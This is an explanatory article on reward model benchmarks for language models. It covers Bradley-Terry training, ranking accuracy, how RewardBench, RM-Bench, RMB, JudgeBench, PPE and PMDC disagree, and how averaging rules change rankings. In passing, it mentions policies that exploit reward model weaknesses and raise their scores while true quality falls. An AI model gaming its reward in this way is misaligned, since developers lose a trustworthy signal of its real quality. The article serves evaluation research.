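# When reward model benchmarks disagree about which model is better

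## What does a reward model benchmark measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several answers and to train the language model that writes the answers. Dozens of reward models are free to download, and developers mostly choose between them by benchmark. A benchmark tests each reward model on a fixed set of prompts for which someone has already decided which answer is better. But benchmarks often rank the same reward models differently, and a reward model with a high score does not reliably lead to a better language model.

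### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are trained on a large set of comparisons. In each one, a person reads a prompt with two answers (sometimes more) and chooses the one they like better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a prompt-chosen-rejected trio. Language models or automatic checks can also make the choice, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes. Nobody gives the answers scores, so training has to infer them from the choices.

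It does so with a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score, with a the score of answer A and b the score of answer B, then

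P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula yields 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that A wins 73% of the time. For each training pair, the developer computes a loss, log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). The loss here is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and the scores of rejected answers down.

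Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. A score of 2 means nothing by itself, and two reward models may use different scales. This is one reason benchmarks use a reward model's ranking of the answers rather than its raw scores.

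Some reward models do not produce a number. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a score, from generative ones, which are ordinary language models instructed to read the answers and judge them in words. Most benchmarks accept both.

### What the scores are for

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model, called the policy, writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that it also makes it more likely that at least one exploits a weakness of the reward model.

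Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the policy. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers with above-average reward and lowers the probability of the rest. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which differ mainly in how they calculate the average. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the policy close to where it started. The reward model's errors now affect the policy's weights, and the answers the reward model scores late in training may be quite unlike those it scored at the beginning.

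Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of better and worse answers and raises the policy's probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen reference model. The resulting policy can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Lambert and colleagues could therefore put DPO models on the same leaderboard as ordinary reward models.

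Some tasks don't need a learned reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, discuss learned reward models alongside rule-based rewards, such as a check that the final answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code. But Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, observe that general-purpose training has no such check and still depends on learned reward models, so choosing between them still matters.

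### Ranking accuracy

Nearly every benchmark reports ranking accuracy, which is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the preferred answer above every rejected answer. A model that scores at random gets 50% on items with one rejected answer. On items with several, the preferred answer must outscore all of them, so random scoring gets 25% when there are three.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example that shows how much the format matters. An answer correctly describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition received 4.48 from one reward model. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, received 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer received 4.66. Treated as two one-against-one items, this is one success and one failure, an accuracy of 50%. Treated as one item with two rivals, it is simply a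 failure. Zhou and colleagues, who built both formats from the same material, report that scores on the one-against-several items were on average 17.5% lower; on questions of helpfulness GPT-4o went from 81.5% to 63.9%. (They call these items "best-of-N", but the answers in them are fixed in advance, whereas best-of-n as a method samples fresh answers from a policy.)

The example also shows that accuracy counts a lead of 0.01 as much as a large one. This is harmless when choosing between two answers, but in training the spread of the scores matters too. A policy optimized hard enough can also raise its score while its true quality falls.

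The order in which two answers appear can sway a generative reward model's verdict, so some benchmarks test each pair in both orders. The chance level then depends on how they combine the two verdicts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that guesses at random each time would be right on only 25% of the pairs, while a reward model that scores each answer separately would still have a chance level of 50%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for legal questions, averages the two results, so random guessing would score 50%.

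### The main benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested their reward model in September 2026 on RewardBench 2, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues), RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Most of the evidence about disagreement between benchmarks comes from these five and the original RewardBench, the first of its kind.

| Benchmark | Size | Prompts and answers | What decided the right answer | Item format |
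|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2024, Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs | Prompts from older test sets such as AlpacaEval, LLMBar and XSTest; answers from many language models, reference solutions, code with bugs | Labels of the source datasets or the construction of the pair, with human checks | One against one |
| RM-Bench, 2024, Liu and colleagues | 1,327 prompts, each with three right and three wrong answers | Prompts from AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH and safety sets; answers mostly from GPT-4o | Human annotators, unit tests, known solutions; for safety, whether the answer rightly refuses or complies | One against one, in nine pairings of style |
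| RMB, 2024, Zhou and colleagues | 3,155 prompts, 17,131 pairs, 3,786 longer lists | Mostly WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations; answers from 14 language models | GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5 | One against one, and one against two or more |
| JudgeBench, 2024, Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs from GPT-4o, 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions from MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench | Automatic checks of correctness | One against one |
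| PPE, human preference, 2024, Frick and colleagues | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models; answers from 20 language models | Visitors' votes | One against one |
| PPE, correctness, 2024, Frick and colleagues | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval; answers from four language models | Automatic checks of correctness | Best of up to 32, and one against one |
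| RewardBench 2, 2025, Malik and colleagues | 1,865 items | About 70% unpublished WildChat prompts; answers from 20 language models or human writers | Depending on the domain: language model judges, checking programs, majority votes, rubrics, manual review | One against three, except in one domain |

An accuracy of 75% means something different on almost every benchmark. On RMB, accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues had three annotators judge a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched the human ones 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model with a perfect score would therefore agree with GPT-4 even where people didn't. On the human preference part of PPE, accuracy measures agreement with individual voters, who also disagree with one another. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling of older preference test sets at 60 to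 70% for this reason. All 21 reward models in the comparison by Wang and colleagues scored between 52% and 71% on the PPE votes.

JudgeBench and the correctness part of PPE judge answers by a check for correctness rather than by taste, so a clumsily written answer still counts as right if it passes. Tan and colleagues defend this by arguing that crowd workers who face a hard problem tend to favour the answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. Such a benchmark can measure little about tone, tact or creative writing, where no such check exists.

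What a benchmark measures also depends on its wrong answers. Many of RewardBench's chat pairs set a strong language model against a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, and a reward model could get these pairs right by recognising the strong model's style. JudgeBench prevents this by drawing both answers in a pair from the same language model, and it uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. RM-Bench writes each answer in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version, so that its hard comparisons set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one. The "Ties" domain in RewardBench 2 differs from the others because its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must put every correct answer above every incorrect one, and its score also depends on whether the gap between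 right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Specialised benchmarks keep appearing, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) for the preferences of individual users. Most benchmarks combine their domain scores into one overall score, but they average them differently.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

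Researchers compare a benchmark with another benchmark, or with results in use, by means of a correlation. Two kinds are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Take five invented reward models, each with a benchmark accuracy and with a score for the language model it helped to train:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank | Trained model's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
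| A | 82 | 1 | 58 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 61 | 2 |
| C | 78 | 3 | 59 | 3 |
| D | 76 | 4 | 62 | 1 |
| E | 44 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. A and D each move by three places and the others keep their ranks, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18. For n models without ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, so 0.10 is close to no agreement.

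The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points come to a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each reward model's difference from the average accuracy (72) by its difference from the average trained score (56), and add the products to get 550. The two sums of squared differences are 1,000 and 330, so we divide 550 by the square root of 1,000 × 330, which gives 0.96.

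Both figures are correct. The high Pearson value comes almost entirely from E, which scores far below the other models on both measures. Without E, the Pearson correlation is −0.71 and the Spearman correlation is −0.80. A benchmark like this one would help a developer rule out very bad reward models but would mislead them when choosing among the good ones. Pearson can also be lower than Spearman. If the two rankings match exactly but the trained scores level off towards the top, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is less than 1.

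Zhou and colleagues use Spearman correlation because scores from different evaluations are not directly comparable. Malik and colleagues report Pearson correlation, which matters when comparing figures from the two papers.

### Two disagreements

Disagreement between benchmarks is the easier kind to observe because it requires no training run. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2 and Starling-RM-34B scores 45.5, but on RMB's pairwise items Starling leads 72.0 to 64.6. This can happen without either benchmark being faulty, because they use different prompts and different sources for the right answer, and a reward model may well be good at one thing and poor at another.

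Disagreement between a benchmark and downstream performance is more serious than disagreement between two benchmarks. Downstream performance is how good the selected answers or the trained policy are, measured separately from the reward model. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test of a reward model, and benchmarks exist largely because running that test for every candidate costs too much. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on imperfect rewards, reports experiments in which accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from policy-gradient training.

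Reward model benchmarks that agree with each other may not agree with downstream results. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE had pairwise Pearson correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. All these benchmarks tracked best-of-n results well, but none closely tracked the results of PPO training.

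## How often do the benchmarks rank reward models differently?

Across the 17 reward models of Malik and colleagues, benchmark scores correlate at 0.89 to 0.98. The team deliberately trained three of these models on preferences with flipped labels, and one of the three scores 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Almost any benchmark will put such a model near the bottom, and a few outliers like this raise a Pearson correlation. The high correlations therefore don't show whether the benchmarks agree about good reward models, which is what a developer choosing among them needs to know.

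### Nine closely related reward models

Nine of the 17 reward models are competently trained and belong to one family. Each started from a version of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They differ in the version used, the preference data and settings such as the learning rate. Malik and colleagues list their scores on five benchmarks next to their best-of-n and PPO results. The last two rows below, calculated from the benchmark scores, compare each benchmark's ranking with RewardBench 2's.

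| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 85.9 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 78.8 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
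| 8 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 49.8 | 77.0 | 57.5 | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| *Spearman with RewardBench 2* | | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| *Pairs in the opposite order* | | 4 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 7 of 34 | 15 of 35 |

Nine models make 36 pairs, and the last row leaves out pairs that tie on either benchmark. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 order one pair in nine differently. RewardBench 2 and the human votes order 43% of pairs differently, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. Model 1 comes first on RewardBench 2 but seventh in the human votes, where model 4 comes first. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes is at least 0.89 across all 17 models, but 0.42 across these nine.

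Some of these reversals are noise. The human preference scores all lie within four points of each other, and with about 16,000 pairs each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the order of models 4 and 7 isn't meaningful. The 1.7-point gap between models 4 and 1 is too large to be chance. The two parts of PPE, which come from the same team, correlate at only 0.08 on these nine models.

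### Twenty-four public reward models

Nine siblings are a narrow sample. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, present eight new reward models from the company Skywork AI and compare them with many older ones on seven benchmarks. (This is not the Liu of RM-Bench.) Their full table includes 24 older reward models that output a score. Calculating the Spearman correlations for these 24 gives:

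| | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preference | PPE correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| RewardBench 2 | | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| PPE human preference | | | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| PPE correctness | | | | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| RMB | | | | | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| RM-Bench | | | | | | 0.46 |

The median of the 21 correlations is 0.35. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 again agree well, ranking 36 of 272 untied pairs of models (13%) in opposite orders. RewardBench and RMB disagree on 130 of 271 pairs (48%), so knowing which of two models scores higher on RewardBench barely helps predict which scores higher on RMB.

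Some models rank at opposite ends of different benchmarks. Starling-RM-34B is last of the 24 on RewardBench and first on RMB. QRM-Gemma-2-27B shares first place on RewardBench 2 (76.7) and is last on both RMB (53.4) and the PPE votes (52.3). The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues has the same figures for QRM-Gemma, but it isn't independent confirmation because it took its older scores from the Skywork table where it could. An outlier like QRM-Gemma could also distort the correlations, but they are still weak without it: RewardBench's correlation rises to 0.28 with the PPE votes and 0.15 with RMB.

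The higher correlations are mostly between similar benchmarks. RMB and the PPE votes (0.68) both use real chatbot conversations and overall judgements of quality. PPE correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench (0.46 to 0.60) tend to use questions with a definite right answer.

How much two benchmarks agree also depends on which reward models are compared. The correlation between RMB and RM-Bench is 0.00 on the 24 older models, but 0.58 when the eight new Skywork models are included. All eight beat every older model on RMB, and seven of the eight do so on RM-Bench. Two benchmarks can therefore agree that a new generation is better than the last one even when their results for the older models are uncorrelated.

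### Human votes and verified answers

PPE shows most directly how much it matters whether human votes or correctness determine the right answer. The human preference part uses votes from 6,120 people on answers by two different language models, and about 45% of the pairs are in languages other than English. In the correctness part, all 32 answers to a question come from one language model, and Frick and colleagues dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. A reward model that responds mainly to fluency or tone can do well on the votes, but these qualities help less when both answers come from the same language model and only one is correct.

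The table shows some of their 2024 correctness results (0.50 is chance), with the RewardBench scores that Liu and colleagues report for the same models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | MATH | MBPP-Plus (code) | Mean of five correctness tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
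| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest RewardBench score here and the lowest PPE correctness score, 13 points behind Athene-RM-70B. The five models that score 89 or more on RewardBench rank in the reverse order on correctness, apart from one tie. When Liu and colleagues ran PPE correctness themselves, Skywork-Gemma scored higher, at 60.1, but the order of the five stayed reversed. The reversal is limited to a few strong models from 2024, but across all 24 older models the two benchmarks correlate positively, at 0.46.

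Rankings also change within the correctness part. OffsetBias scores highest at code, 30 points above InternLM2-7B, but scores below InternLM2-7B at mathematics. A generative reward model's rank also depends on its judging prompt. With the prompt from Arena-Hard, a test set for chatbots, Claude 3.5 averaged 0.68, just behind Athene-RM-70B. With a prompt from AlpacaEval, it averaged 0.59, below InternLM2-7B.

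### Natural and induced errors

A benchmark needs wrong answers, which its builders can get by collecting a language model's natural mistakes or by inducing mistakes deliberately. Frick and colleagues use only natural mistakes, which they call "unforced" errors. They argue that induced errors may carry telltale signs and that a reward model will mostly encounter natural ones in use. The factuality domain of RewardBench 2 includes both natural mistakes and answers from language models that Malik and colleagues instructed to insert subtle errors.

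The team compared versions of this domain with only natural errors, only induced errors, and both. Reward models scored lowest on natural errors alone, which suggests that they are good at spotting induced ones. The team still kept 269 items with induced errors alongside 213 with natural ones, because the items with natural errors were too few on their own.

Other domains of RewardBench 2 use only one kind of error. In "Focus", all the errors are induced by altering the prompt slightly, so the answers miss the point of the original. In "Precise Instruction Following", they are natural failures to obey a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. QRM-Gemma scores 95.4 on Focus and 37.2 on Precise Instruction Following. The two tasks differ in other ways, so induced errors can't explain the whole gap. But a model that is strong on induced errors and weak on natural ones would do better on RewardBench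 2 than on PPE correctness, where all errors are natural. QRM-Gemma scores only 54.8 on PPE correctness.

The language models that wrote the answers also matter. Malik and colleagues had their reward models score answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. They found that reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. A benchmark with many Llama answers among the preferred ones could therefore favour reward models built on Llama. RewardBench 2 draws on a wide pool of language models partly for this reason.

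Hard questions can separate whole classes of reward models. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 204 hard mathematics problems with answers by reasoning models. All the tested reward models that reason at length before judging scored higher (73.7% to 78.7%) than those that don't (55.1% to 69.1%).

### Style traps

RM-Bench tests the effect of style more cleanly. Its hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, while in its easy comparisons the correct answer is the more elaborate one. Liu and colleagues report both scores for nine older reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. InternLM2-20B gets 79.4% and 62.8%. Across all nine models, the Spearman correlation between the easy and hard scores is −0.57.

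So which reward models a benchmark favours depends on whether its better answers also tend to be longer and better formatted. But a reward model can do well on both the easy and the hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight new models, scores 97.0% on the easy ones and 86.5% on the hard ones, and a version trained on more data scores 97.6% and 93.5%.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) finds a similar split between types of reward model. On RM-Bench, generative models that write out their reasoning do better on hard comparisons, and models that output only a score do better on easy ones. J1-Llama-70B, which reasons, beats the score-only INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B on RM-Bench (82.7 to 73.8) but loses to it on JudgeBench (60.0 to 70.2). Part of the JudgeBench gap may arise because JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as errors, which can't hurt a model that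 scores each answer separately.

### Saturation and tuning to RewardBench

Many reward models score close to the maximum on RewardBench. Fourteen of the 24 older models score between 90.2 and 95.1 on it, but the same fourteen range from 56.3 to 76.7 on RewardBench 2 and from 53.4 to 70.5 on RMB. Liu and colleagues observe that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, results on other benchmarks may improve, worsen or stay the same.

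When scores are this close, the details of a test run can decide the ranking. Liu and colleagues report an RM-Bench score of 64.7 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which makes it last of the 24. Wu and colleagues report 72.1, which would put it level with the fifth. ArmoRM scores 59.7 on JudgeBench in the Skywork table and 53.2 in the one by Wang and colleagues. Some of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from laboratories getting different results on the same benchmark.

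Another possible cause is that developers have tuned their models to RewardBench, the oldest and most popular of these tests. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models share a base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlate less for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that those developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

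There is little evidence that tuning models to RewardBench explains the disagreement. The two versions of RewardBench have a rank correlation of 0.90 among the 24 older models in the Skywork table, nearly all from outside developers, and the same correlation among Malik and colleagues' nine models. Tuning might show up more clearly against a different kind of benchmark, and RewardBench's correlation with the PPE human votes is only 0.16 for the 24. But it is also weak, at 0.35, for the nine, which the team says it tuned for downstream performance or trained for open-ended exploration. The correlation can evidently be weak even when developers aren't trying to raise their RewardBench scores.

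### Competitions on contested answers

All these benchmarks use a fixed set of items, and two good reward models will agree on many of those items. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, PMDC, that instead searches for the answers on which two reward models differ most and uses a judge to decide only those cases.

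1. They collect prompts from six existing test sets, among them MMLU, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, and have a language model rewrite them into harder variants that the reward models are unlikely to have seen. They then draw 1,000 prompts and get five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
2. Ten reward models score all 5,000 answers. Because their scales differ, each model's scores are stretched or squeezed so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
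3. For two reward models A and B and two answers to the same prompt, the discrepancy is the absolute difference between A's preference and B's:

   |(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

Suppose reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, while reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.6. A's preference for the first answer is 0.6 and B's is −0.2, so the discrepancy is 0.8. The method keeps the ten largest discrepancies for each pair of reward models. Ten reward models make 45 pairs, which gives 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picks the better answer in each case. A reward model gets a win if it agrees with Claude and its opponent doesn't. If both prefer the same answer, neither wins. A Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns human choices into reward scores, turns the wins into one overall ranking.

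Judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 comparisons. The ranking barely changed when Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure with new samples of prompts and language models. The results were much less stable when they chose the cases at random. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

Eight of the ten reward models also appear in the Skywork table:

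| Reward model | PMDC rank (of 10) | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 | 60.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 | 52.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 48.3% | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 | 62.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.2 | 70.6 |
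| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 | 77.3 |

The reward model that ranks last of eight in PMDC scores highest of the eight on all seven fixed benchmarks. Across the eight models, the PMDC ranking has a Spearman correlation of −0.29 with RewardBench 2 and −0.90 with the PPE votes. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well a reward model performs on unfamiliar and contentious cases.

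The ten models' rates of agreement with the judge average 49.9% because, in nearly every dispute, one of the two models agrees with the judge and the other doesn't. A model with a rate of 24.9% disagreed with the judge in about three quarters of its most extreme disputes with other models. The rate doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary prompts, where the same model may well agree with both the other models and the judge.

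The rescaling in the second step could also favour some models. If a few extreme scores squeeze the rest of B's scores into a narrow band, B's preferences are all close to zero, and the largest discrepancies are the cases where A's preference is strongest. A is more likely to be right about those cases than about an average one.

Style may matter too. In several cases that Luo and colleagues print, the losing reward model preferred a shorter answer and the judge preferred a fuller one. For a prompt about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both answers correctly explained that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and the judge chose the longer one. The winner of the competition is an earlier version of the Skywork-Gemma model that scored 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, while the model in last place scored 86.5% on them. The competition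 may therefore partly reward the preference for elaborate answers that RM-Bench penalises. High agreement between Claude and the human judges doesn't rule this out, since people may also like fuller answers.

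## Can the way scores are averaged change which model wins?

The way a benchmark combines its domain scores into a single number can change which model wins, even when the questions and the models' answers stay the same. Two benchmarks can also disagree because they contain different questions.

### Three ways to combine domain scores

Take a benchmark with K domains. Domain k has n_k items, and a reward model has accuracy a_k on it.

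- Domain mean = (a_1 + … + a_K) / K
- Sample-weighted accuracy = (n_1 × a_1 + … + n_K × a_K) / (n_1 + … + n_K)
- Worst-domain score = the smallest of a_1, …, a_K

Sample-weighted accuracy is the share of all benchmark items that the reward model gets right. This is useful if the benchmark's mix of items resembles the prompts a developer will use, but the mix is often an unplanned result of how the benchmark was built. For example, RM-Bench's chat domain began with 519 prompts and ended with 129. The rest were removed, mostly because they failed some check.

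The domain mean measures how well a reward model does if every domain matters equally. It depends on how the benchmark's builders divided the items into domains, but not on how many items each domain has. The first RewardBench puts code and mathematics into one section, which makes up 22% of the overall score. RM-Bench treats them as two of its four domains, so together they make up half of the score.

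A model's expected accuracy on any mix of these domains is at least its worst-domain score, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. The drawback is that this score reflects accuracy in only one domain.

### The rules in use

| Benchmark | Overall score |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Weighted mean of five sections, one of them at half weight |
| RewardBench 2 | Domain mean of six domains with 102 to 495 items |
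| RM-Bench | Domain mean of four domains with 129 to 529 prompts; three difficulty levels count equally |
| RMB | Plain mean of four accuracies: pairs and longer lists, each for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| JudgeBench | Sample-weighted accuracy over 350 pairs |
| PPE, human preference | Sample-weighted accuracy over all pairs with a clear vote |
| PPE, correctness | Domain mean of five test sets of nearly equal size |

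The oldest benchmark has the most complicated rule. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, count every prompt equally within the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety sections of RewardBench. In Reasoning, they raise the weight of the 447 mathematics pairs until these count as much as the 984 code pairs. A fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of four test sets from older preference data. These have between 221 and 9,000 pairs, and each test set counts equally. The final score is

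(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

The team halved the weight of Prior Sets because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. Even at half weight, the section can change which model wins. RM-Mistral-7B leads stablelm-2-12b-chat by 79.3 to 77.4, but without Prior Sets it trails by 79.8 to 81.0. Two other models on the same leaderboard have no Prior Sets result, and their scores are the mean of the other four sections, so the score column mixes two averaging methods. Later tables seem to leave the section out. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 89.0 in 2024, or 90.8 without Prior Sets, and Liu and colleagues list it at 90.4 in their Skywork comparison.

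RM-Bench averages over style as well as over domains. Liu and colleagues, who built it, pair each of three styles of right answer with each of three styles of wrong answer, and the overall score is the mean accuracy over all nine pairings. Three pairings are easy, three are hard, and in the other three both answers have the same style. A preference for elaborate answers raises the easy accuracy and lowers the hard accuracy, so their average largely hides it. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the best hard accuracy of the 20 models on the published leaderboard (69.4%, 13 points ahead of the next), but its easy accuracy is only 57.5%, and it comes fourteenth overall. Weighting the domains equally also affects the ranking. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes tenth, but would come third if every prompt counted equally, because it is the best of the 20 at mathematics, the largest domain.

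RMB mixes pairs and longer lists, which have different chance levels. On pairs alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats Starling-RM-34B by 80.1 to 78.5. Starling does better on the lists and leads by 71.2 to 70.6 in the overall score that Zhou and colleagues report.

Two papers average GPT-4o's JudgeBench results differently. Tan and colleagues count all pairs equally, which gives 56.6%. The Skywork team reports the same four category scores but takes their plain mean, which is 59.8%. The choice can also change which model ranks higher. InternLM2-20B-Reward leads Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 63.4 to 62.3 when pairs count equally, but trails 62.0 to 62.5 when categories count equally.

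### A reversal on RewardBench 2

The table that Malik and colleagues publish for RewardBench 2 has Gemini 2.5 Pro in fifth place and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in sixth:

| Domain | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 | 96.4 | −15.9 |
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 79.9 | −4.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 94.0 | −5.9 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 77.0 | +12.8 |
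| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 61.9 | 50.0 | +11.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.1 | 72.9 | +8.2 |
| *Domain mean* | | 79.5 | 78.4 | +1.1 |

Skywork is ahead in the three largest domains and Gemini in the three smallest. The domain mean gives each domain a sixth of the weight, so one Ties item counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item. Malik and colleagues don't report a sample-weighted score, but their domain scores and item counts are enough to calculate one. Weighting by sample gives the three large domains 76% of the weight, and Skywork leads 84.4 to 80.4.

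The Ties domain isn't scored as plain accuracy, so treating its score as a share of correct items is an approximation. Dropping Ties hardly changes the sample-weighted result, where Skywork still leads by 85.1 to 80.4. But it changes which model has the higher domain mean, putting Skywork ahead by 79.5 to 79.2. Dropping either of the other two domains that Gemini wins also puts Skywork ahead.

Gemini has the higher worst-domain score, 61.9 to 50.0. Precise Instruction Following is the worst domain for all 21 models in the table, so this score mostly shows how a model does in the hardest domain, which may not be where that model is unusually weak. Gemini has the second-highest score of the 21 in Precise Instruction Following, but it is unusually weak in Focus, where it comes last.

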